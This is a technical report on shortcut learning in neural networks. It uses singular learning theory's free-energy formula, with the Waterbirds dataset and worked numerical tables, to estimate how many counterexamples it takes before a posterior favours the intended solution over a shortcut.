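# How many counterexamples it takes to break a shortcut: the count predicted from loss and complexity, and the counts measured

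## Shortcuts, counterexamples and the two quantities being traded

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to predict a label from an easy feature that usually accompanies it in the training data, instead of from the feature the designers intended. The models here are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias among the other names for the problem. The paper explains that ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, regardless of which feature is the right one, so it favours an easy feature that nearly always agrees with the label.

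Much of the vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which classifies the rules a network could learn by the data they work on. Many rules fail on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on data from elsewhere, where the easy feature no longer predicts the label. The intended solution works on that data too. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from that hospital's overall pneumonia rate.

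Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons, with images where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing once position no longer tracked shape. They point out that nothing in the training data could have shown the network which rule people wanted, since position and shape agreed on every image. A single star in the top left would have changed that, because only the shape rule labels it correctly. A training example on which the shortcut feature points to the wrong label is called a *breaking example*. One may well be too few to change what the network learns, and this report is about how many it takes.

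A *shortcut solution* is a setting of the network's weights that predicts the label from the easy feature, and an *intended solution* is one that predicts it from the feature the designers meant the network to use.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset whose counterexamples are easy to count. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other birds "landbird". The background is the shortcut feature. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The remaining 5% of each group appear on the other background and are the counterexamples.

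Label and background together give four groups. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists the number of training images in each. The table below shows these counts and the accuracy of two imaginary classifiers. One uses only the background, and the other uses only the bird and gets one image in twenty wrong in every group.

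| Group | Training images | Goes by the background | Goes by the bird, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 95% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 95% |
| Average over all 4,795 images | | 95% | 95% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 95% |

Average accuracy cannot distinguish these two, so researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Real networks tend to fall between the two columns. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), for example, a simple classifier on top of a small pretrained image network reached 97.3% accuracy on landbirds on land and 56.5% on waterbirds on land.

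Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds in the test set, so that the rare groups would contain enough images to measure accuracy. The background rule would therefore average only 50% if every test image counted equally. They instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which brings the rule's average accuracy back to 95%.

*Just Train Twice* (2021) calls waterbirds on land and landbirds on water the two *minority groups*. All the breaking examples are in these groups, 56 in the first and 184 in the second. If m is the number of breaking examples and n is the size of the training set, Waterbirds has m = 240 and n = 4,795, so 5% of the training set are breaking examples.

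However, the 240 is a nominal figure, which matters when comparing it with a predicted count. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in the dataset are labelled as waterbirds because the species have similar names, and that some of the background photographs already had birds in them. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird and shown on land counts as a counterexample, even though the bird matches its background. A handful of these would matter in a group of 56. After corrections, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% published earlier. The two figures come from different training runs, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

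### What a wrong answer costs

Accuracy measures only whether an answer was right. Training uses a finer measure, *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A model that gives the correct label 99% has a loss of 0.01 nats, and one that gives each of two labels 50% has a loss of 0.69. If a model gives the wrong label 99%, leaving 1% for the correct one, its loss is 4.6. If it gives the wrong label 99.9%, its loss is 6.9.

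If the background rule on Waterbirds is always 99% confident, its loss is about 1,105 nats on the 240 counterexamples and about 46 nats on the other 4,555 images, so 5% of the data produces 96% of the loss.

A shortcut can have a lower loss if its predictions are less confident. In the training set, 98.4% of images with a land background show landbirds, and 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds. A classifier that uses only the background minimizes its log loss by predicting those frequencies. It then loses 4.2 nats on each waterbird on land and 1.9 on each landbird on water, and its total training loss falls from 1,151 nats to 809. Its accuracy stays the same because it still assigns every image to the same class. The *loss gap*, the extra log loss of the shortcut solution over the intended one (written δ when it is per breaking example), therefore depends heavily on how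 confident the shortcut's predictions are.

The theory uses log loss because it also has a meaning in probability. The total log loss of a setting of the weights is the negative logarithm of the probability that setting assigns to the labels. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible settings and updates it on the data to get the *posterior*. If two settings start out equally probable and one has a total loss 4.6 nats higher, that one is about a hundred times less probable in the posterior.

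That reasoning implies that a single counterexample should count heavily against a confident shortcut, but it compares only one exact setting of the weights with another. Any rule worth considering has a neighbourhood of settings that implement it nearly as well, and the posterior adds up probability over that neighbourhood. A slightly worse rule can therefore be more probable than a better one if its neighbourhood is much larger.

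### Complexity as a volume of weights

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is a Bayesian theory that makes the size of those neighbourhoods precise. The version that applies to one solution at a time comes from Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Start from a solution that sits at the bottom of a valley, so that no nearby weights have lower loss. The loss here is the average over all the data the source could produce. Choose a small tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. Then shrink ε and see how fast the volume shrinks with it. For small ε the relation is, in the simplest case,

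V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, and it serves as the measure of complexity. When λ is low the volume shrinks slowly, which means that many nearby weights do almost equally well and nobody has to specify them very exactly. Lau and colleagues put this in bits as well: halving a tolerance that is already small takes about λ further bits of precision.

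In a regular model, the kind classical statistics deals with, every weight has its own effect on the loss. Suppose there are two weights and the loss near the solution rises as w₁² + w₂². The settings that keep this rise within the tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. With d weights, λ = d/2.

Now suppose the loss is w₁²w₂⁴. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form two crossing lines. Here λ = 1/4. One can see the difference numerically by letting both weights range from −1 to 1 and computing the share of that square where the loss is within tolerance.

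| Tolerance ε | Loss w₁² + w₂² (λ = 1) | Loss w₁²w₂⁴ (λ = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 53% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 19% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 6.2% |

Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 and the region around the cross by a factor of about 3. (Some losses bring in a logarithm too. For a²b², an example in *Math for AI safety* (2026), the volume shrinks as the square root of ε times a logarithm of 1/ε. The exponent still does most of the work.)

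Neural networks are of the second kind, which are called singular. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, a co-author of Lau's, mentions the simplest reason. In a common type of network, one can scale up the weights going into a unit and scale down the weights coming out of it without changing any output. This is possible everywhere in the network's space of weights, so by itself it is a technicality. The more important fact is that some solutions leave the weights freer to change than others without affecting the loss. Murfet gives a simplified example with ten weights. Near one solution the loss is a sum of ten squares, so λ = 5. Near another it is a sum of only eight squares, which leaves two weights free to take any value, so λ = 4. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) interprets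 2λ as an effective number of parameters, which is ten for the first solution and eight for the second.

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by making small changes to the weights around a solution and recording how much the loss rises. Their estimates match the known values for deep linear networks, a simplified type, with up to 100 million parameters. Ordinary image networks have no known values to compare with, and for these they trust comparisons between similar models more than the absolute numbers. They also note that λ depends on the distribution of the data. This complicates predicting the number of counterexamples, because adding breaking examples changes the distribution and may change the complexity of both solutions as well as their losses.

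### The question

The *complexity gap*, written Δλ, is the intended solution's λ minus the shortcut solution's. The working premise is that this gap is positive. For example, telling a lake from a forest probably takes fewer precisely set weights than telling a gadwall from a landbird, but this is a guess until someone measures it for the particular network and task.

With no breaking examples, both solutions can fit the training data equally well. According to *Patterning* (2026), the posterior then favours the solution with the lower λ, which is the shortcut. Each breaking example adds to the shortcut's loss and leaves the intended solution's loss roughly unchanged. Singular learning theory combines loss and complexity in one quantity, the free energy, in which λ is weighted by the logarithm of the number of examples. With enough breaking examples, the shortcut's extra loss should outweigh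 its advantage in simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, derive a similar trade-off from data compression, where a learner moves to a more complex feature only once that feature shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the rule.

How many counterexamples does it take before the theory predicts the intended solution over the shortcut? Do real networks need the same number to stop failing on inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer?

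There are three reasons to expect at least some mismatch between the predicted and measured counts. First, the two solutions are not the only candidates. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found large networks that appear to use the shortcut for most images and memorise the exceptions. Second, the theory describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent, which starts from one setting of the weights and adjusts it step by step to lower the loss. Whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety*. Third, gradient descent learns some things before others, which a posterior does not. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small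 two-layer network trained on data whose true label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, with a simpler linear feature available as a shortcut. The two features compete during training, and the paper proves that the shortcut comes to dominate when its correlation with the label is at its strongest.

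## Deriving the critical count from the free energy

A solution's posterior probability is proportional to a sum over the settings of the weights in its neighbourhood. Each setting contributes its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the training labels. The *free energy* of the neighbourhood is minus the natural logarithm of this sum, so a solution with lower free energy is more probable, and a difference in free energy converts to odds in the same way as a difference in loss.

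### Watanabe's formula

Nobody can carry out this sum for a network of realistic size. On large datasets, however, the result depends mainly on two numbers. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives the free energy of a neighbourhood as

F = nL + λ log n + terms of order log log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss at the lowest point of the neighbourhood. The first term is therefore the total loss of the solution, and the second is its complexity penalty.

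The penalty follows from the definition of λ as the rate at which a volume shrinks. If a setting's average loss is ε above the lowest in the neighbourhood, its total loss over n examples is nε higher, which multiplies its contribution to the sum by e^(−nε). With 10,000 examples, a setting that is worse by 0.0001 nats per example contributes about a third as much as the best one, and a setting that is worse by 0.001 contributes less than a twenty-thousandth as much. The sum is therefore roughly the best setting's contribution times the volume of settings whose average loss is within 1/n of the lowest, which is about c · (1/n)^λ. The negative logarithm of this product is nL + λ log n − log c. More data narrows the 1/n tolerance, and a solution with a higher λ loses volume faster as a result.

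In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2, so each weight adds half of log n to the penalty. Watanabe points out that the formula then reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models.

The proof requires the examples to be independent draws from one fixed source and the weights to lie in a closed and bounded region. The logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the model's must also be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) lists these conditions and some mild requirements on the prior. Lau and colleagues add that every setting of the weights must give some probability to everything the source can produce. This rules out a shortcut that is 100% certain, because its loss would become infinite at the first counterexample.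 Watanabe also requires that, close to the minimum, the variance of the log ratio is at most a fixed multiple of its average. Without that condition, the free energy grows differently.

Real networks do not always meet these conditions. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) worked out the exact loss of a very small network and found it analytic at many of the solutions they cared about, but not at one family of them. The network used rectified linear units, a common type that outputs zero for any negative input, and the sharp corner at zero makes the loss non-analytic at those solutions.

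### Subtracting one solution's free energy from the other's

Take a training set of n examples, m of them breaking. Suppose the shortcut and the intended solution do equally well on the other n − m, and the shortcut loses δ nats more on each breaking example. The shortcut's total loss is then mδ higher, and the intended solution's complexity penalty is Δλ log n higher. Leaving out the smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the intended solution is

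log-odds = mδ − Δλ log n

The two solutions are equally probable when this is zero, which happens at the *critical count*

m* = Δλ log n / δ

Dividing m* by n gives the *critical share*.

With no breaking examples, only the complexity penalty remains. The posterior odds are then n^Δλ to 1 in favour of the shortcut, so collecting more data of the same kind increases them.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) state the same trade-off in *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper on AI alignment. They compare a simple but misaligned solution with a complex aligned one as the amount of data grows and its mix stays fixed. The posterior favours the simple solution as long as n/log n is smaller than Δλ divided by the average loss gap per training example. If a share m/n of the examples is breaking, that average gap is δm/n, and substituting it gives the formula for m*. They use the result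 to argue that a perfect specification may not be enough, because even if the aligned solution has the lowest loss of all, the posterior may still favour a simplified version of what the designers wanted when data is limited.

Murfet and Troiani (2026) arrive at the trade-off in *Programs as Singularities* by studying a learner that infers a computer program from examples of its inputs and outputs. They remark that an incorrect program can dominate a correct one at small to moderate n if it fits well on average and has a low λ. A shortcut solution is an incorrect program of this kind.

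### A worked example

In an invented example, Δλ is 20, as it would be if the intended solution had to fix forty weights that the shortcut leaves free. Both solutions are 99% confident in every answer. On a breaking example, the intended solution gives the correct label a probability of 99% and the shortcut gives it 1%, so δ is the logarithm of 99, about 4.6 nats.

With n = 10,000, log n is 9.21 and the intended solution's extra penalty is 184 nats. Dividing by 4.6 gives m* ≈ 40. Equivalently, the odds before any breaking examples favour the shortcut by 10,000^20, or 10^80, to 1. Each breaking example divides those odds by 99, so about 40 examples make them even.

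With n = 1,000,000, log n is 13.8 and m* is about 60. The dataset is a hundred times larger but the critical count is only 50% larger, so the critical share falls from 0.4% to 0.006%. The table gives m* for some other values.

| Complexity gap Δλ | Confidence of both solutions | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 90% | 63 | 84 | 126 |
| 20 | 99% | 30 | 40 | 60 |
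| 20 | 99.9% | 20 | 27 | 40 |
| 100 | 99% | 150 | 200 | 301 |

Changing Δλ by one changes m* by two examples at n = 10,000 and by three at n = 1,000,000. Predicting m* to within ten examples at n = 10,000 therefore requires knowing Δλ to within five, which is difficult with current methods of estimating λ.

People who collect data usually control the source and size of the dataset, and the number of breaking examples grows with the dataset. If 1% of examples are breaking, m is n/100, and solving the equation for n shows that the two solutions are equally probable at about 3,560 examples, 36 of them breaking. With 1,000 examples, the posterior favours the shortcut because only 10 are breaking and 30 are needed, but with 10,000 it favours the other solution because 100 are breaking and only 40 are needed. If 5% of examples are breaking, the two solutions are equally probable at about 550 examples,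 27 of them breaking.

In Waterbirds, 240 training examples, or 5%, break the shortcut. If the shortcut solution makes its predictions with 99% confidence, those examples are enough for the posterior to favour the intended solution unless Δλ is greater than about 130. Nothing obvious rules out a gap that large in a network with millions of weights.

Watanabe's formula also covers learners that give the data more or less influence than Bayes' rule does. He multiplies the log loss by a factor β before forming the posterior, which makes the critical count roughly Δλ log n / (βδ). At β = 2, the forty breaking examples become about twenty. As β grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on the weights with the lowest training loss, however little volume surrounds them. In this limit, which is maximum likelihood, a single breaking example is enough to favour a perfect intended solution over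 the shortcut. The critical count therefore comes entirely from averaging over neighbourhoods of weights. This matters for gradient descent, which does not do this averaging explicitly.

### A shortcut that hedges

Fixing the confidence at 99% is artificial, because the formula uses the lowest loss in each neighbourhood. As on Waterbirds, a shortcut that can adjust its confidence has the lowest loss when it predicts exceptions at the rate they occur. Here, that means giving probability m/n to the label that contradicts the easy feature.

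It then loses log(n/m) on each of the m breaking examples. On each of the others it loses about m/n, which adds up to about m over the whole dataset. The total is

m (log(n/m) + 1)

If the intended solution's confidence is adjustable, it can approach certainty and the loss can approach zero, because the solution has no exceptions. The critical count is then the value of m for which m(log(n/m) + 1) = Δλ log n.

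With Δλ = 20, the critical count m is about 27 at n = 10,000, about 24 at n = 1,000,000, and still 22 at n = 10^12. It falls slowly towards Δλ because, for very large n, log n dominates both sides of the equation, multiplying m on one side and Δλ on the other.

Hedging reduces the shortcut's loss but still lowers the number of examples needed to displace it, because the intended solution gains more from being able to adjust its confidence. At n = 10,000 and m = 27, hedging reduces the shortcut's total loss from 225 nats to 187. It reduces the intended solution's loss from about 100 nats, which comes from being only 99% sure on each of 10,000 examples, to nearly zero. If only the shortcut could adjust its confidence and the intended solution stayed at 99%, the critical count at n = 10,000 would rise from 40 to about 44.

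As n grows, m* rises in one version of the example and falls in the other. It changes little in both, so the small change is the safer prediction to test.

### How sharp the switch is

Near the critical count, each further breaking example adds δ to the log-odds of the intended solution. Moving the odds from 9 to 1 against the intended solution to 9 to 1 in its favour takes 4.4 nats, which is slightly less than one example when δ = 4.6. The table follows the original case, with n = 10,000 and 99% confidence, assuming that the intended solution and the shortcut are the only candidates.

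| Breaking examples | Log-odds for the intended solution | Its posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | −9.6 | 0.007% |
| 39 | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| 40 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 41 | +4.2 | 98.5% |
| 42 | +8.8 | 99.98% |

Accuracy on the minority groups should rise sharply at the threshold, because within two or three examples nearly all the posterior probability moves from weights that get these inputs wrong to weights that get them right. A less confident shortcut widens the transition only a little. At 90% confidence the critical count is 84, and the odds still go from 1:9 to 9:1 within two examples. With hedging, the switch is slightly sharper than in the table because each extra breaking example adds log(n/m), or about 5.9 nats.

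Watanabe describes such jumps as a general feature of singular models. As data arrive, the posterior of a singular model can move abruptly from one neighbourhood to another, whereas in a classical model it narrows gradually around one setting. He calls this abrupt move a phase transition and warns that such moves make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong.

Random sampling could easily blur the step in an experiment. If each dataset has 10,000 examples drawn at random from a source in which 0.4% are breaking, the number of breaking examples averages 40 with a standard deviation of about 6, and roughly a third of the datasets have fewer than 34 or more than 46. Minority-group accuracy averaged over many such datasets would climb gradually as the share of breaking examples rose, even if it jumped in every individual run as the count passed 40. A fair test has to fix the count exactly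 and report individual runs. It should also use the same task and kind of network throughout, because a difference of one unit in Δλ moves the threshold by two examples.

### What an experiment could check

An experimenter who varies the number of breaking examples could contradict the formula in several ways.

- The critical count should rise in proportion to Δλ. Making the intended feature harder to compute, while leaving the shortcut feature alone, should raise the number of breaking examples needed.
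- It should fall as δ rises. A shortcut that makes the network very confident should need fewer counterexamples than one that leaves it unsure, provided that the complexity gap is the same.
- It should hardly depend on n. Adding ordinary examples to a fixed set of breaking ones should do little, whereas enlarging the whole dataset at a fixed share should eventually make the network abandon the shortcut.
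- In a single series of runs the switch should take no more than a few examples.

The dependence on n is the easiest of these to test because it doesn't require measuring λ. Under the formula, the count grows by half when the dataset grows from 10,000 examples to a million. If real networks need a fixed share of breaking examples, say 5%, the count would instead grow from 500 to 50,000, and the formula would be wrong by more than any plausible error in Δλ could explain.

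Testing the sharpness doesn't require measuring λ either, but it is less decisive. A gradual rise could mean that the network is not behaving like a posterior, or that the posterior moves one by one through several intermediate solutions that use the intended feature to different extents.

### What the dropped terms can do

The formula for m* keeps only the two terms that dominate when n is very large. At a threshold of forty breaking examples, each side of the balance is only 184 nats, and the omitted terms that do not grow with n can be a sizeable fraction of that. Every 4.6 nats of difference between the two solutions in these terms moves the threshold by one example.

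The next term in the expansion is usually the smallest concern. *Patterning* writes it as minus (k − 1) log log n, where k, the multiplicity, is a whole number that describes the geometry around the solution in more detail than λ does. At n = 10,000, log log n is 2.2. If the two solutions differ by one in multiplicity, the threshold moves by about half an example.

The constant terms can do much more. Go back to the forty weights that the intended solution fixes and the shortcut leaves free. Suppose the prior for each is a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the intended solution needs each weight to have size w, and moving one of them away by a distance x raises the average loss by hx²/2. In this simple case the sum over the neighbourhood has an exact answer for large n, and the intended solution's extra penalty is

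20 log(n h σ²) + 20 w²/σ²

instead of 20 log n. The critical count at n = 10,000, with δ still 4.6, comes out as follows.

| Prior width σ | Weight size w | Curvature h | Critical count |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Leading term only) | | | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 24 |

A prior ten times wider raises the penalty by the same amount as a hundredfold increase in data, because it spreads the same probability over a wider range of weights, leaving less near the values that the intended solution needs. A flatter minimum lowers the penalty. None of these changes affects Δλ, which is 20 in every row.

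The critical count also depends on how many copies each solution has. Renumbering a network's hidden units doesn't change its outputs, so every solution has many copies, and the posterior sums over them. In a layer of 100 units, a shortcut that uses one unit has 100 copies, while an intended solution that uses five units in different roles has about 9 billion. This difference lowers the intended solution's free energy by 18 nats relative to the shortcut's, so it takes four fewer counterexamples to break the shortcut.

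Chen and colleagues had to account for constant terms in practice. Their small network compresses six inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them. One solution arranges five of the inputs as the corners of a regular pentagon, and another all six as a hexagon. The hexagon has the lower average loss (0.048 against 0.069) and the higher λ (8.5 against 7). It also needs larger weights, which a normal prior makes less probable, and they put this difference at 2.75 nats. With that term included, the formula predicts that the posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. When they sampled from the actual posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. Without the term, the same equation gives about 445. For another pair of solutions, they report a switch at 327 examples without the constant and 380 with it.

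In this example, an asymptotic formula gave roughly the right answer at a few hundred examples, which is encouraging. But the answer needed a correction of about a third, and Chen and colleagues could calculate that correction only because they knew the weights of both solutions exactly. They describe the constant terms as not well understood, and treated the prior as their main source. They add that at low n, small changes in λ or in the constants can determine whether a transition happens at all.

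Others who use the formula give similar warnings. Murfet and Troiani call λ a starting point for the theory and expect some of the smaller terms to matter a lot when the learner infers programs. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the same log-odds to the training of small networks built like language models. They note that the smaller terms need not cancel, especially at low n.

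The prior can change λ itself. Watanabe's example is Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often use to avoid building in an opinion. It is zero exactly at the singular points, and under it λ is never below d/2, so the degenerate solutions lose the low λ that made them simple. The bell-shaped priors that people usually assume for network weights do not have this effect.

### A fixed count is not a fixed source

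A larger difficulty is that the theorem's first condition requires all the data to come from one source that stays the same as n grows. This holds if breaking examples make up a fixed share of the data, such as 1%, but not if their number stays at forty while the dataset grows. Forty examples are 0.4% of the data at n = 10,000 and 0.004% at n = 1,000,000, so each dataset size has a different source, and in the limit the source produces no breaking examples. The theorem therefore supports the calculation at a fixed share more firmly than it supports the claim that m* grows like log n.

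One can still apply the formula to a single dataset by treating it as a sample from a source with share m/n, but λ and the constants then belong to that source. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) stresses that λ depends strongly on the training data, and *Patterning* uses this dependence to raise the λ of an unwanted solution by reweighting the data. Breaking examples might therefore raise the shortcut's complexity as well as its loss, or they might raise the complexity of the intended solution, which would partly offset the shortcut's higher loss. The formula for m* leaves out both effects because it treats Δλ as a constant.

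The shortcut may also stop being a proper minimum. Chen and colleagues assume that the lowest point of each neighbourhood is in its interior. With enough breaking examples, a downhill path may lead from the shortcut towards the intended solution. The boundary between the two neighbourhoods would then be arbitrary, which would make the comparison somewhat arbitrary too.

Some weights may affect the loss only on breaking examples, for instance because they correct an answer that the easy feature would otherwise get wrong. Only the m breaking examples constrain such a weight, rather than all n examples, so it adds about half of log m to the free energy instead of half of log n. With 40 breaking examples in 10,000, that is 1.8 nats per weight instead of 4.6. If all forty of the intended solution's extra weights were of this kind, the two solutions would be equally probable when 20 log m = 4.6m,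 which gives a critical count of about 10 regardless of the dataset's size.

On Waterbirds, a network that classifies every image by the bird's shape needs most of its extra weights each time, so its penalty should stay close to 20 log n. A network that classifies by the background, and uses the bird's shape only to correct cases where the two disagree, is closer to the other extreme. Both classify the minority groups correctly, but in this example one needs four times as many breaking examples as the other.

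## How memorised exceptions and noisy features change the count

The formula m* = Δλ log n / δ compares only two solutions, but a large network can learn a third kind, which keeps the shortcut and memorises the counterexamples one by one. The formula also assumes that the intended feature is clean, so that a solution based on it fits ordinary examples as well as the shortcut does. In photographs the intended feature is often hard to make out, since a bird may be small or half hidden while its background fills the frame.

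### Storing the exceptions

Suppose a network goes by the background but has also stored the right answer for each of the m breaking examples. Its training loss is then as low as the intended solution's, so the loss gap vanishes and only complexity separates the two. Assume that each memorised example raises λ by a fixed amount c. Memorising then adds cm log n to the shortcut's free energy, while the intended solution's extra penalty is still Δλ log n. The logarithms cancel, and the two solutions are equally probable at

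m* = Δλ / c

regardless of the size of the dataset.

A weight that all the data constrain adds ½ to λ, so c = 0.5 corresponds to one extra weight per exception. With Δλ = 20, as in the earlier example, the critical count is then 40. If five exceptions could share one weight, c would be 0.1 and the count would be 200. At c = 0.1, the 240 breaking examples in Waterbirds would be enough to break the shortcut only up to a Δλ of 24, compared with about 130 under the simple formula.

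The intended solution must also beat the plain shortcut, so the critical count is the larger of Δλ/c and Δλ log n / δ. Memorising can therefore raise the count but never lower it. It raises the count only when storing an exception adds a smaller penalty than getting it wrong, that is, when c log n < δ. With δ = 4.6, this holds up to about 10,000 examples if c = 0.5, and for any dataset that anyone could collect if c = 0.1.

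How small c can be depends on how the network stores the exceptions. The most obvious method is to list them. Picking out m examples from n takes about m(log(n/m) + 1) nats, which is also the total loss of a shortcut that hedges. The critical count is therefore the same as with hedging, about 27 for 10,000 examples.

If the exceptions are arbitrary, a Bayesian learner can't do much better than the list. The probabilities it gives to all possible sets of exceptions add up to at most one, so its free energy, averaged over those sets, is at least the length of the list. For 200 exceptions among 10,000 examples, the list is about 980 nats long. At c = 0.1 the memorised part would account for only 184 nats, so the shortcut itself would have to carry a penalty of about 800. Memorising therefore probably raises the count less for a true posterior than the example with c = 0.1 suggests. This limit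 doesn't apply to gradient descent, which doesn't weigh solutions by their volume.

The assumption that each memorised exception adds a fixed amount of complexity has some support when every label is random. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) puts the complexity of such a dataset at about N log |Y| for N examples and |Y| classes, or 0.69 nats per label with two classes. Every example in such a dataset is an exception, so identifying the exceptions takes no extra information.

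Experiments suggest that c, the complexity needed to memorise each example, is roughly but not exactly constant. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave random labels to photographs and measured how wide a network had to be to fit them within 100 passes through the data. The width grew as roughly the 0.4 power of the number of photographs. The number of weights grows approximately as the square of the width, so sixteen times as many labels needed about nine times as many weights. If the number of weights per label were constant, the exponent for width would have been 0.5. Images made of random pixels gave exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 under the same training settings. The number of weights is only a stand-in for λ, but these results don't suggest that c changes by orders of magnitude with the size of the dataset.

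Attri and Guth also compared networks that had started from different weights and memorised the same random labels. The networks agreed on the training images but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones. So a network that has memorised 56 waterbirds on land has probably learned little that would help it classify another one.

A linear classifier can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut instead of using the intended feature to fit them. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trained one on data with an intended feature that always tracked the label and a shortcut feature that agreed with it 90% of the time. They scaled the shortcut up so that gradient descent would learn it faster. The classifier used the shortcut first, then moved to the intended feature to fit the exceptions, and ended up classifying new exceptions correctly. When they added random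 features that were different for every example, the classifier used those to fit the exceptions instead, so its training loss went to zero while it kept the shortcut.

A version of this has been proved for very large datasets with many random features. If the shortcut is strong enough relative to the noise, it has to agree with the label on only 50.1% of training examples for the classifier to use it on new data. Nearly half the training set could therefore be breaking examples without stopping the classifier from using the shortcut.

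### When the intended feature is noisy

Now leave memorising aside and suppose that the intended feature is sometimes unclear. On each ordinary example the intended solution loses δ′ nats more than the shortcut, and on each breaking example it still loses δ less. The log-odds in its favour become

mδ − (n − m)δ′ − Δλ log n

and setting this to zero gives

m*/n = δ′ / (δ + δ′) + Δλ log n / (n(δ + δ′))

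The second term is nearly the old critical share and shrinks as the dataset size n grows. The first term does not depend on n, so it sets a minimum share of breaking examples. Below that share, more data of the same kind only makes the shortcut more probable.

Even slight noise makes the first term dominate. If the shortcut assigns the correct label 99% probability on ordinary examples and the intended solution assigns it about 94%, δ′ is 0.05. With δ = 4.6, the minimum share is about 1.1%, or roughly 10,750 examples in a million. Δλ stays at 20 in the table.

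| Training examples | Critical count, clean feature | Critical count, δ′ = 0.05 | Critical share, δ′ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 147 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | about 10,810 | 1.1% |

The two versions are hard to tell apart with a thousand examples, but they differ by a factor of 180 with a million. At a million, complexity, the quantity that singular learning theory adds to the comparison, accounts for about 60 of the 10,810 counterexamples.

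In the Waterbirds figures, a hypothetical classifier that uses the bird and gets 5% wrong in every group makes almost exactly as many mistakes on each kind of bird as one that uses the background. If each classifier's confidence is matched to its error rates, both have a total training loss of about 809 nats, even though their worst-group accuracies differ. The choice between them then depends on complexity, and more data with the same proportions would not change the result.

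### Using both features

If the bird and the background are both noisy and their errors are independent, a classifier that combines them beats one that relies on either alone, given enough data. When each feature points to the correct label 95% of the time, a classifier that relies on one loses about 0.20 nats per example, and one that combines them loses 0.083. Over 10,000 examples, the combination saves about 1,150 nats, enough to offset an increase in λ of 125. The saving is proportional to n, while the penalty for a higher λ is proportional only to log n, so the saving eventually exceeds the penalty. If the intended feature is always correct, combining the two saves nothing, because the shortcut adds no information.

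The best combination treats the background as evidence worth log((n − m)/m) nats, which is 2.9 nats when 5% of examples break the shortcut and 6.9 when 0.1% do. The network then classifies a breaking example correctly if the bird itself provides stronger evidence for the correct class. As breaking examples become more common, the network classifies clear pictures of birds correctly before unclear ones, so accuracy rises gradually.

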